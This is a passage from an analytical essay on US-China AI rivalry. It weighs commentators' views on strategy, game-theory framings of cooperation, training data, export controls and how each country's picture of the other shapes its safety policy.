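Lu is fair about the trade-offs but less reliable on the documents. He says China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI, although the five-year plan had done so three months before he wrote. He also dates American groundwork for AGI to a 2016 Obama administration report, but that report said general AI was at least decades away. Lu seems to have made the same mistake about America that many Americans make about China, seeing a long-term plan in what was mostly a series of unconnected policies.

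Chan, writing from Washington, has a similar view. He thinks Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as cars and robots, and he asks whether the United States is "even running the right race". Cai thinks the contrast between American frontier research and Chinese applications is partly true but too neat. She expects the two paths to converge as America works on power grids and manufacturing and China works on basic research, chips and frontier models. The evidence since Chan wrote in early 2026 supports her view, particularly Liang Wenfeng's plans for DeepSeek and Z.ai's plans for self-improving systems.

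Sheehan says the two countries differ in the stories they tell about AI. In his account, Xi sees AI as a help to a great many industries, while AGI has always been "the anchor" for Americans. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk suggested to Thompson, in what he called a hot take, that American developers got their picture of the future from the science fiction they read when young. Chinese laboratories in Graylin's July report thought of AGI more plainly, as a system "smart enough to do human work".

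Graylin uses game theory to argue that American strategy is incomplete. He says Washington treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does. He prefers the stag hunt as a model, in which two hunters who cooperate catch a stag that feeds both for a month, while either can catch a hare alone and eat for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

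In the stag hunt, diplomacy can change what both sides do if it raises trust enough. A hunter should go for the stag if there is more than about a 25% chance that the other will join in, because a 25% chance of four weeks' food is worth, on average, the one week's food the hunter could get alone. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, so the two countries would need inspections and penalties.

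Graylin's own use of the stag hunt is doubtful, however. He casts superintelligence as the stag and says America is chasing it alone. But building it doesn't require two countries, so America might well succeed alone. The stag hunt fits joint safety work much better, because neither country can fully protect itself from the other's accidents. Sheehan thinks the prisoner's dilemma is real, and Graylin himself allows that it may describe the national security side of the competition. Graylin adds that repeated play rewards cooperation. This is often true, but only if each side can see what the other did, and secret training runs are much harder to detect than tariffs.

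### Ambitions and achievements

Qian argues that Americans overrate China because they mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer when she asked how big. She concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

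Data is one of her best examples. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and large platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. This is evidence against the assumption, which Americans often make, that surveillance and a huge population give Chinese laboratories better training data. Raw text also matters less than it did. She cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026. Much of the growth has been in later training, which needs specialised data that Chinese laboratories still buy from outside.

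The American reaction to China's 2017 plan supports her. Transformer dates the fear of losing an AI race to that year, when the State Council published a list of goals. An article sponsored by the defence contractor Booz Allen soon said America faced a defining moment comparable to the space race.

But Americans have also underestimated Chinese laboratories, which is why DeepSeek's R1 surprised them. And some claims dismissed as exaggerations are true. Chinese open models are among the most widely used in the world, and China does build power stations much faster than America. *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* (Webster, 2026) suggests measuring a country's lead by counting the tasks that a particular user can do with its models but not with the other country's. By this measure, America leads on the hardest tasks, and China leads wherever someone needs a strong model that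 runs on their own machines without the developer's permission.

Qian would reply that none of this lets China take the lead at the frontier during a slowdown, and she is probably right on that narrower question. She is less convincing when she treats the problem as mainly psychological, because an official who knows who is ahead may still worry about Chinese models spreading abroad.

Some people who want fewer export controls overstate China's position, as hawks do. Graylin, for example, said in spring 2026 that Chinese frontier models were two to three months behind American ones, when most measurements showed a gap of four to eight months. A small gap supports his argument that denying China chips has failed, but it also supports others' argument that America can't risk slowing down.

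### How each country's picture of the other changes its plans

The effect is easiest to see in trade. American officials restricted chips because they expected China to use them for frontier AI, and Beijing then limited purchases of American chips because it expected Washington to cut them off again. Cai says outside pressure can force progress, but only slowly and only if China also builds up basic research and industry. If companies just duplicate one another's work, pressure could make the gap permanent.

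The effect on safety policy is harder to measure. In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying mainly that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The warning may have influenced him, though his explanation doesn't show that it did.

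Samm Sacks of the research institute New America was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there complained about the plan's first line, saying that talk of a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it fits with how Chinese state media described the pacing proposal a year later as an American attempt to write the rules.

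The American plan of July 2025 has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, contrary to Graylin's claim that it and the Chinese plan of the same month don't mention each other. His broader point, that neither government had planned for talking to the other, was fair at the time. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 begins to correct this.

Chinese laboratories told Graylin that export controls make AI less safe, because a company short of compute cuts back on testing first. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but if they are even partly right, the chip restrictions in Amodei's plan would give American laboratories time for safety work while leaving Chinese ones with less capacity for theirs. The danger would extend beyond China, because people elsewhere could run an unsafe Chinese model if its weights were open.
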